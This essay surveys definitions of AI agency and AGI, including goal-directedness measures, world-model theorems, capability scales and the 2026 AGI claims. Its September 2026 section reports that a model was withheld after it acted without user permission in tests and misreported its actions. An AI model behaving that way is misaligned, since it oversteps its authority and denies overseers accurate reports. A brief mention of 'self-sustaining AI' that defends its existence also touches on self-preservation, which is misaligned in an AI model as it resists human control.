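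A system scores 0 if it acts at random or can't affect the outcome. The maximum score is the natural log of the number of options, summed over all the decisions. Ten two-way choices therefore allow up to 6.9, because each choice is another chance to see evidence of a goal. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, which was not true of some of the measures in the previous section. Surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the full 0.69, since its behaviour is no more likely to be an accident than that of a mouse that always finds it. The paper suggests adding a minus sign to the score in such cases if one prefers to call this negative goal-directedness.

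The same paper tested MEG in a small grid world where a simulated agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. As the researchers made more of the agent's moves random, the score fell toward zero. They also made the task easier by counting more squares as the goal. For an optimal agent, the score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. More policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. When a program instead searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's moves, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like a system with a narrower goal.

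The falling ball is a problem for this measure. The formula allows us to treat the ball's movement as a decision between up and down. The ball always goes down, so it scores 0.69 for the goal of being low, the same as the perfect mouse. Earlier, we could dismiss the ball's supposed goal because the law of gravity predicted its fall just as well, but MEG only compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing.

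### Changing what actions do

Kenton and his co-authors avoid this by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This is stricter than the working definition in the first section because it requires an experiment, at least in principle. Their simplest example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow as well as any valve could, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm does meet the definition, since it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

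The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability p and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. At first p is 0.75 and q is 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left, so its chance of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent.

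| Chance of moving as intended (p) | Chance that cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |

Kenton and colleagues describe the experiment with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens in a single trial: which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it got the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism variables are the slipperiness of the ice, p, for the mouse's position, the cheese's usual location, q, for its reward, and its decision rule for its choice. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has formed a habit, changes only an object-level variable and gives the mouse no chance to adapt, whereas moving it in every trial changes the mechanism, which the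 mouse can learn to adapt to.

The experimenters change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed and let the mouse learn. If they move the cheese to the left, the mouse's decision rule changes from right to left. If they make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, the rule also changes.

They then check why the mouse responds. Suppose they hand out cheese by a coin toss, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese now ignores changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Suppose instead that they carry the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. Its choice can't affect whether it gets cheese, so it should now ignore the cheese's location too. If its rule still changed with that location, the change would not be for the sake of the cheese. A variable counts as a decision if its mechanism passes these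 checks, and as a goal if decisions respond to it for its own sake.

Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that designed it. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. The finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer changes.

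This bears on the first section's question of which algorithm should get credit for control. If developers tuned a shop system for one town's customers, its good results might be due to the developers, as the thermostat's are. But a system can also adapt without retraining, if it detects during the year that its discounts have stopped working and switches to another approach. The procedure that learned is then part of the system and moves with it to the next shop.

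The causal account's result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the real goal is missing from the model, the method labels whatever leads directly to it as the goal. It also counts agents with the same goal, such as a human and a robot assistant, as a single agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, objects that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse counts as an agent only if the experimenter labels some variables as mechanisms. The causal account also gives only a yes or no answer, while MEG gives a degree.

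| | Feedback | Flint | Intentional stance | MEG | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling ball | No | Only in something like a bowl | No | Maximum, if "up or down" counts as a decision | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, together with the house | Useful to some observers | Maximum, if it never errs | Only with its design process |
| Mouse | Yes | Yes, if it gets round obstacles | Yes | 0.19 or 0.69 in the cases above | Yes, if it can learn |
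| Firm | Yes, if it reacts to results | Yes, within limits | Yes | High, if its prices serve the goal | Yes |

The accounts agree about the mouse and the firm, provided the mouse learns and the firm is attentive. They disagree about the ball and the thermostat, which respond well only to the circumstances they were made for. The causal test is the most relevant to a control definition, because breadth requires a system to cope when its actions stop having their usual effects. MEG could still measure how goal-directed a system is. The MEG paper suggests calculating it under deliberately changed conditions as well as ordinary ones, which would reveal the ball's failure to adapt, but leaves that for later work.

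### Does every behaviour fit some goal?

A familiar objection to attributing goals to systems is that one can always invent a goal after the fact. Any system perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what it did. One could then say that an asteroid that hit a town had the goal of hitting it, and if every system has a goal, attributing one explains nothing.

Under MEG, whether a system counts as pursuing a goal depends heavily on which variables define the goal. Suppose a mouse on a long row of squares steps left, right, right, then left. If the goal is to take exactly those steps, the mouse scores the maximum of 4 bits, as it would for any fixed sequence of four steps. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* therefore recommends defining goals over the state of the world, not the system's own actions. Suppose the goal is instead to end on the starting square, as the mouse did. Of the 16 possible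 sequences, 6 end there, and an imaginary mouse with only that goal would choose each of the six equally often, so the score falls to log₂(16/6), or 1.4 bits. Even that is too high for a single trip, because we picked the goal after seeing where the mouse stopped. Over many trips, a mouse that wandered at random would end up in each square about as often as chance predicts, and its score would fall toward 0.

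For the same reason, the paper advises against measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. But leaving out actions can make the score misleadingly low if the system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

Another remedy is to penalize complicated goals. Laurent Orseau and two co-authors did this in 2018 by giving simpler goals a higher prior probability. "Get the cheese" is a simpler goal than "take exactly these steps", which has to list every step. But the length of a description depends on the language used, which is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's score.

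The feedback account answers the objection, because a goal of doing whatever one does never produces an error signal and so can't control anything. Flint could point out that the mouse doesn't return to its exact route after a disturbance, and Dennett could add that a goal invented afterwards doesn't help predict the next trip.

The causal account turns that last point into an experiment. Suppose a mouse reaches some cheese by a particular route, and we wonder whether it wants the cheese, wants to take that route, or is merely repeating a habit. We first move the cheese and give the mouse time to learn. If it wants the cheese, it will go somewhere new, but in the other two cases it will take the old route. We then put the mouse in a vehicle whose steering is reversed. If it wants to take the route, it will learn to steer the opposite way to stay on it, but if it is repeating a habit, it will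 make its usual turns and trace a mirror image of the route. No finite number of experiments can rule out every more complicated goal made up to fit the results, but each such goal also implies a result for the next experiment, and there is no reason to expect that result to be right.

### What capable systems must have learned

The causal test is used to determine whether a system would adapt. Two theorems concern what a system must have learned if it adapts well. Both address an old dispute in AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could emerge from systems that react to their surroundings without representing them. Others thought that general intelligence needed a world model, which could be used to predict the consequences of actions.

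In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered a system that makes one decision, knows how good each result would be, and faces many changes to its environment. They proved that if the system chooses optimally under every change in a certain broad class, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal structure of everything that affects its success, along with the probabilities. If the system is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small shortfalls the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The result holds for almost all environments, except some finely balanced ones.

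The proof works by finding the point at which a change of circumstances flips the system's decision. For example, suppose that carrying an umbrella is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 50 per cent. We tell the system that rain is certain with probability m and that otherwise the weather is as usual. If it starts to carry the umbrella when m reaches 0.2, then the usual chance of rain, r, must satisfy 0.2 + 0.8r = 0.5, so its choices imply a forecast of 37.5 per cent even though it never stated one.

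Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, and the theorem needs this. It covers only tasks where the decision doesn't change the part of the environment that determines success, such as classifying images. That excludes running a shop, and steering in general. (A later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), announces in its title an extension to decisions that do have such effects.)

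In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) directly studied systems that steer. Their environment has finitely many states, and the system can see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The system takes any of these goals as input and achieves it with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. This is close to a limited version of Liron Shapira's goal-completeness, with the numbers n and δ replacing the vague word "effectively".

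Under these assumptions, the policy alone determines an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the system two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. For example, the goals could be at most k on-time deliveries in the next n orders from a supplier, or more than k. The value of k at which the system switches goals, divided by n, is close to the supplier's on-time rate.

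If P is 0.5, and the system achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.11. With 501 steps it is at most 0.03. Even a system with a poor success rate must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But if P is 0.01, the bound for 51 steps is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the system might do this well and still leave a rare event, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, out of its model entirely. A system that pursues only immediate results needs no model at all, and Richens and colleagues proved that one can learn nothing useful about the probabilities even from perfect performance on such goals.

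These results count against Brooks's proposal as a route to general agents, but such agents "contain" a model only in the weak sense that someone with access to the policy could extract the model by querying it enough times. An enormous table listing the best action for every state and goal would qualify, although it never predicts or plans anything. The converse of the theorems is also false, since a weather simulation has an excellent model but doesn't pursue a goal.

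The assumptions don't fit a real shop, where much is hidden and customers' habits change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the hidden information. The changing habits matter more for the question of agency, because the 2025 theorem assumes a world whose rules stay fixed. The enormous table could therefore satisfy the theorem and still fail the causal test, since nobody would rewrite its entries when the heater started to cool the room.

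## How does this differ from defining AGI by what language models can do?

Evaluators apply a capability definition by choosing a set of tasks, deciding how well a system must do on them, and comparing its results with people's. They don't have to find out whether the system pursues a goal. Capability definitions differ mainly in which tasks they include, which people they use for comparison, and how they combine the results.

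### Levels of AGI

The best-known scheme comes from Google DeepMind, and one of its authors, Shane Legg, also co-wrote the one-sentence definition of intelligence on which the control definition draws. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and proposes a grid with two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

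| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
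| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, language models wrote short essays at the competent level, but they were at the emerging level in mathematics and most other tasks, so they counted as Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI", whereas the definition in OpenAI's charter corresponded to Exceptional AGI.

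The grid is not itself a test. The paper doesn't list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, although it says the share will probably be very high but below 100 per cent, since people are inconsistent too. It recommends that testers keep adding new tasks. It also says the list should include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, both of which the shop system from the first section would need.

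"Levels of AGI" sets out six principles, two of which bear on the comparison with control. "Capabilities, not processes" means that a system doesn't have to think as people do, or be conscious, to count as AGI. The same is true under the control definition, which also depends on what a system achieves. "Potential, not deployment" means that a system only has to be shown to be able to do the tasks. If deployment were required, a law against using the system would stop it from being AGI, even though the system itself hadn't changed.

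A separate scale for autonomy runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. A consultant does substantial work but only when asked, while an expert leads the work with guidance from a person. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but people don't have to use them. One owner might let an AGI run her shop while her neighbour uses the same AGI only to answer questions. The scale describes how much independence people give a system, whereas the control definition concerns how much the system could use well.

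### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI by a more specific standard, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by analysing which test results tend to correlate. One version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six, such as smell and touch, and based their ten on the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 per cent, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

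| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2% | 4% |
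| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores date from October 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

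The total depends on the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues present as one reasonable choice among many. If long-term memory storage counted for 20 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51 per cent instead of 57. They also warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage, and be badly impaired by "amnesia", so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sorts definitions of AGI into families, adds that the psychological theory is independent of AI but the choice of tests, weights and pass mark is not. It says people who use such a score should disclose those choices.

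Hendrycks and his co-authors say that their score doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects. Some of the tests show why the score wouldn't directly predict control either. "Planning" means devising a sequence of actions to reach a goal, which is closer to writing a business plan than to running a shop. "Adaptation" means working out an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback. That skill is useful when a supplier goes bankrupt, but it is only a small part of what is needed to deal with the problem.

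### The argument that AGI is already here

In a 2026 Nature commentary, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that language models already have general intelligence. They began with a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account for their university, UC San Diego, they looked for strong performance across a broad range of fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They did not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman abilities.

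Chen and his co-authors sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They concluded that leading models had reached the lower two tiers.

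They mainly argue that the evidence we accept for understanding in people should also be enough for machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site about the commentary, quotes them as saying that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads. We often do so on weaker evidence than we already have from language models.

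In a reply, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that benchmarks test particular capabilities under controlled conditions, so success on them doesn't entail general intelligence. Such success is better evidence of other abilities in people than in models, because people's abilities tend to go together. A student's olympiad medal is also fairly good evidence that she can remember what she did last week, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. This doesn't refute Chen and his co-authors, since a mathematician with severe amnesia may still be highly intelligent, but his mathematical ability wouldn't be enough reason to leave him in sole charge of a shop.

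Chen and his co-authors also considered the objection that language models lack agency. They accepted that the models don't form independent goals or start anything unprompted, and that even coding agents typically act only after a user gives them a task. But they argued that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, though they thought autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Their example of intelligence without autonomy was the Oracle of Delphi, which they treated as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

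Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, objected that the oracle example assumes without argument that a common view of intelligence is wrong. On that view, a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Whoever is right about intelligence, the oracle would not meet the control definition, because its answers, like the business plan in the first section, have no effect until somebody acts on them.

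### Answers, tasks and results

Scoring answers one at a time doesn't measure what happens after a mistake. Suppose two systems each run a shop, making one important decision a day, and a single uncorrected mistake is enough to close the business. Both get 99 per cent of their decisions right, so a test that marks each decision separately would give them the same score. The first system never notices its mistakes, so its chance of keeping its shop open for a year is 0.99^365, or 2.6 per cent. The second catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, so its chance is 0.999^365, or 69 per cent.

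The definitions also differ over who divides the work into tasks. The control definition doesn't require a system to choose its own ultimate goal, so a coding agent doesn't fail it just by waiting for a user to provide one. But if a business owner asks for a profitable year, the system has to work out for itself that it should look for another supplier or check whether it is selling something below cost. When a language model is tested with a question about pricing, the person who wrote the question has already noticed that pricing needs attention.

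The definitions also differ on whether to test the model alone or together with its harness. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use one ability to hide the lack of another. For example, developers make up for missing long-term memory by putting large amounts of text into the model's working memory, and for unreliable recall by connecting the model to a search engine. Under a control definition, the workaround is part of the system. If a model with a good set of notes keeps the shop open, it doesn't matter that the model alone would have forgotten its supplier's name. However, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that relying on long inputs will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the weakness should show up in the shop's results as well as in the memory score.

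The control definition also depends on what a system would do if someone ran it, so it differs less from a capability definition than the contrast between potential and actual effect suggests. The main difference is the evidence needed, which is success on the chosen tasks for a capability definition and better outcomes than there would have been without the system for a control definition. Testers could gather some of the evidence about outcomes in a realistic simulated shop, but Morris and colleagues point out that systems can do worse in use than in tests. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as an expert system in theory, but thought it might be only competent in practice because most people found it hard to write good instructions for it.

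### What each kind of definition misses

Capability definitions can overlook what the person using the system contributes. Someone usually chooses the next question, notices when an answer is wrong and decides when the work is finished. If a shopkeeper with an AI adviser has an excellent year, her own decisions were part of the reason, and the adviser's test scores don't measure how much they contributed. This human contribution is easy to miss while people supervise the system, but its absence causes problems when they stop.

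Control definitions have the opposite problem with oracles, which answer questions but don't act: an oracle can rate low on control and still have enormous effects on society. A system that could tell chemists which molecule would cure a disease might change far more lives than one that could run any shop in the country, though it would do so only through the chemists. One could treat the chemists and the oracle as a single system, but then the control could no longer be credited to the algorithm.

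A test of control also gives less information about why a system failed. If an AI system bankrupts a shop it was running, its developers know that something went wrong but may not know what. A score of zero for long-term memory storage identifies a specific weakness they can work on. The control definition also has no agreed pass mark, whereas capability definitions state one, such as matching the median skilled adult or scoring 100 per cent across ten abilities, even if the choice is debatable.

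Both kinds of definition can miss dangerous systems that are not general. Hendrycks and colleagues list several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen. They also distinguish AGI from "self-sustaining AI", which could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Such a system would have a lot of control, though perhaps over a narrow range of outcomes.

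### Profiles of agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, take a middle position by rating systems from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Autonomy is how much a system can do without direction or oversight. Efficacy combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it acts in, which may be simulated, mediated (its outputs affect the world only through people), or physical. Small effects in the physical world get the same efficacy rating, 3, as larger effects through people. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal, through balancing many subgoals, to creating new goals and interpreting vague ones. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle.

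| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same generality, but Claude with its tools rates higher on everything else. A definition based only on the range of tasks would not capture this difference. The Waymo car is more autonomous than either and has larger physical effects, but it can only drive. The control definition roughly requires a system to be as independent as the car and much more general than the chatbots, and none of these systems is both.

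The ratings apply to a system in a particular setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment, and they recommend reassessing it for each use. This suits their purpose of helping regulators decide how much oversight a system needs.

To measure control, the profile would need a fifth rating for how reliably a system achieves its goals. Efficacy measures how much a system can change, whether or not the changes serve its goals, so a system that ruins a shop could score as high as one that saves it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that empowerment might be used to measure efficacy, but empowerment doesn't measure skill either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five dimensions, but reliability in achieving goals isn't one of them. It does add learning and "temporal coherence", the ability to stay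 consistent in memory, context and intent. Any system would need temporal coherence to run a shop for a year.

### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra. At the news conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on this as about the time AGI was created, perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived.

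A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which represents AGI researchers, compared the published evidence with tests that researchers had proposed, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and ten varied tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage had said beforehand that success on at least eight of their tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

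The evidence was impressive but incomplete. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of very difficult mathematics problems), 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use) and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gaps between these scores don't by themselves show that Astra is better at solving problems than at carrying out work. For the imitation game, AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities researchers had proposed. AGI Society concluded that there was no generally accepted test for AGI.

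It was also unclear which system deserved the credit. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI had announced a proposed proof for a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalize and check it. The harness also made a large difference to Astra's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which was 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved Astra's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

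The definitions in this section give different answers about whether Astra is AGI. For Chen and his co-authors, AGI had arrived before Astra, so September was not a turning point. Morris and colleagues' grid can't classify Astra without an agreed list of tasks. The ten-ability definition would require Astra to match an educated adult on all ten, including memory storage. A control definition would require evidence that Astra can get sustained results in many situations without a person correcting its course, and the scores above don't provide that evidence.

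Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), a column published on 4 October, explains much of the dispute by distinguishing AI that does well-defined tasks under supervision from AI that we could leave to work alone, like an employee with the keys to the office. The column suggests that Brockman probably meant the first kind, while people who say that AGI has not arrived mean the second, or something beyond human ability altogether. It also describes an order by President Trump that tells US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". For now the order keeps the existing legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Like a control definition, this legal definition refers to influence on the world, but it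 sets no minimum, so a program that recommends films would qualify.

The day before Trump signed the order, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model sometimes carried out tasks in tests without asking the user's permission, and didn't always report accurately what it had done. An owner would have good reason not to put such a system in charge. But this behavior doesn't necessarily mean the system lacks control in the sense used here, because a system can steer very effectively toward an outcome its owner would have refused.

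## Does general intelligence require goals?

A system that runs a shop for a year has to steer toward some goal, even if the owner chose it. An oracle, which only answers questions, seems not to need one. Researchers disagree about whether such an oracle could be generally intelligent. Some hope to build very capable systems that pursue no goals, because they think those would be safer.

### Predicting and steering

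In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, counts anything that does this work as intelligent, however it works inside. It compares intelligence to an engine, since a rocket engine and a hamster wheel both produce motion but have little in common inside. The stock market does some predicting, because today's share price is a decent guide to tomorrow's, and a chess engine does some steering.

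Predictions can be scored objectively by taking the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster thinks a delivery has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time, it can expect to score about −0.50 on average by reporting 80 per cent and −0.54 by reporting 90 per cent, while claiming certainty risks an infinite penalty. Using the probability itself as the score would reward exaggeration, because the honest report would average 0.68 and claiming certainty would average 0.8. Under the logarithmic score, forecasters with the same information tend to agree more as they improve. Goals have no such score, and two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which roughly implies that any system that pursues outcomes without waste acts as if it had probabilities and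 a utility function. Evidence can correct the probabilities, but the utilities could be anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't build a system that makes hard predictions and leave out the steering, because hard prediction itself takes steering. To predict the physical world, a system may have to design an experiment, start building the apparatus, find that it needs stronger magnets and change its plan. Even deciding what to think about next requires some strategy.

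### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further and calls having a goal "the essence of intelligence" in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He adopts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggests that language models have the goal of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Sutton answers that this isn't a goal about the world, because predicting the tokens that arrive doesn't influence them.

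Sutton also argued that a system needs a goal in order to learn from experience. When a language model replies in a conversation, nothing in its setup defines what the right reply would have been, so the model can't learn from how the conversation goes. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. Patel objected that a model good enough to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of actions.

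If training can give a language model a goal in mathematics, such models may lack goals elsewhere because of how developers train them. (Whether they have the right algorithm for learning on the job is a separate dispute.) Sutton himself pointed out an exception to the argument about learning. Someone who predicts events can check the predictions against what happens, which provides a standard of correctness without any reward. A system that forecasts events, rather than people's words, could therefore learn without having a goal about the world.

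Sutton could still say that such a system isn't intelligent by McCarthy's definition. But a commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* pointed out that the goals in that definition need not be the system's own, since one can imagine an intelligent servant. A forecaster could do the computational part of achieving somebody else's goal. Sutton is also less dismissive of language models than the interview suggests. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

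### Services and simulators

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as the mind of a rational agent. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, spreads general ability over many systems that each perform a bounded task. One service might forecast a shop's sales, another might compare suppliers, and others might develop new services as people need them. Agents are one kind of product among many in this model. In a talk at EA Global, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "AGI", and that he avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent.

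Such a collection could meet a capability definition of AGI without having any overall goal. Whether it meets a control definition depends on what coordinates the services. For example, when the main supplier goes bankrupt, someone or something has to notice and use the service that compares suppliers. If the owner does this, she does much of the steering. If a coordinating program does it, the collection as a whole steers toward whatever goal she gave the program. An owner who wants to take a year off has good reason to buy such a program.

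The "Simulators" view, named after a 2022 essay, holds that a language model can produce the behaviour of many characters without sharing their goals. The same model can continue a letter from an owner trying to save her shop or from a rival trying to close it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly considers a model trained only to predict human text not to be goal-directed, although a prompt can evoke a particular "persona" that is.

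Bengio and his co-authors aren't reassured by the simulator view, in which goals belong to the characters a model plays and not to the model itself. If software gives the model a goal in its prompt and carries out whatever the character decides, a supplier receives the same orders whether the goal belongs to the model or only to the character. They also say that models typically become goal-directed when developers train them further on instructions and people's ratings. The simulator view therefore fits a model best before that further training.

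### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues say that agency depends on intelligence, "affordances" (the ways a system can act on the world), and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its only actions would be reporting probabilities, and it would have no preferences about outcomes.

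The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the data and, like AIXI, gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine then answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose a shop's sales fell in June, and the world model gives a 70 per cent probability to the theory that roadworks caused the fall and 30 per cent to the theory that a new rival did. If the chance of sales recovering after the road reopens is 90 per cent under the first theory and 20 per cent under the second, the machine puts the overall chance at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 per cent.

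An ordinary language model learns what people would say, including their mistakes, lies and ambitions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting most sources into records that somebody said something. If a supplier writes that a delivery will arrive on Friday, the data record only that the supplier wrote this, and the system has to estimate separately how likely the delivery is to arrive then. The system can then use the supplier's wish to keep a customer to help explain the message, without imitating it.

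The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it depends only on a fixed set of data and the initial weights of the theories. Developers may not reward a prediction for what happened after someone used it, or choose between versions of the system on that basis. With fixed data, a prediction can't improve the system's score by causing the predicted event. Without this rule, if banks stopped lending to shops the system expected to fail, a version that predicted more failures might look more accurate because it had caused some of them.

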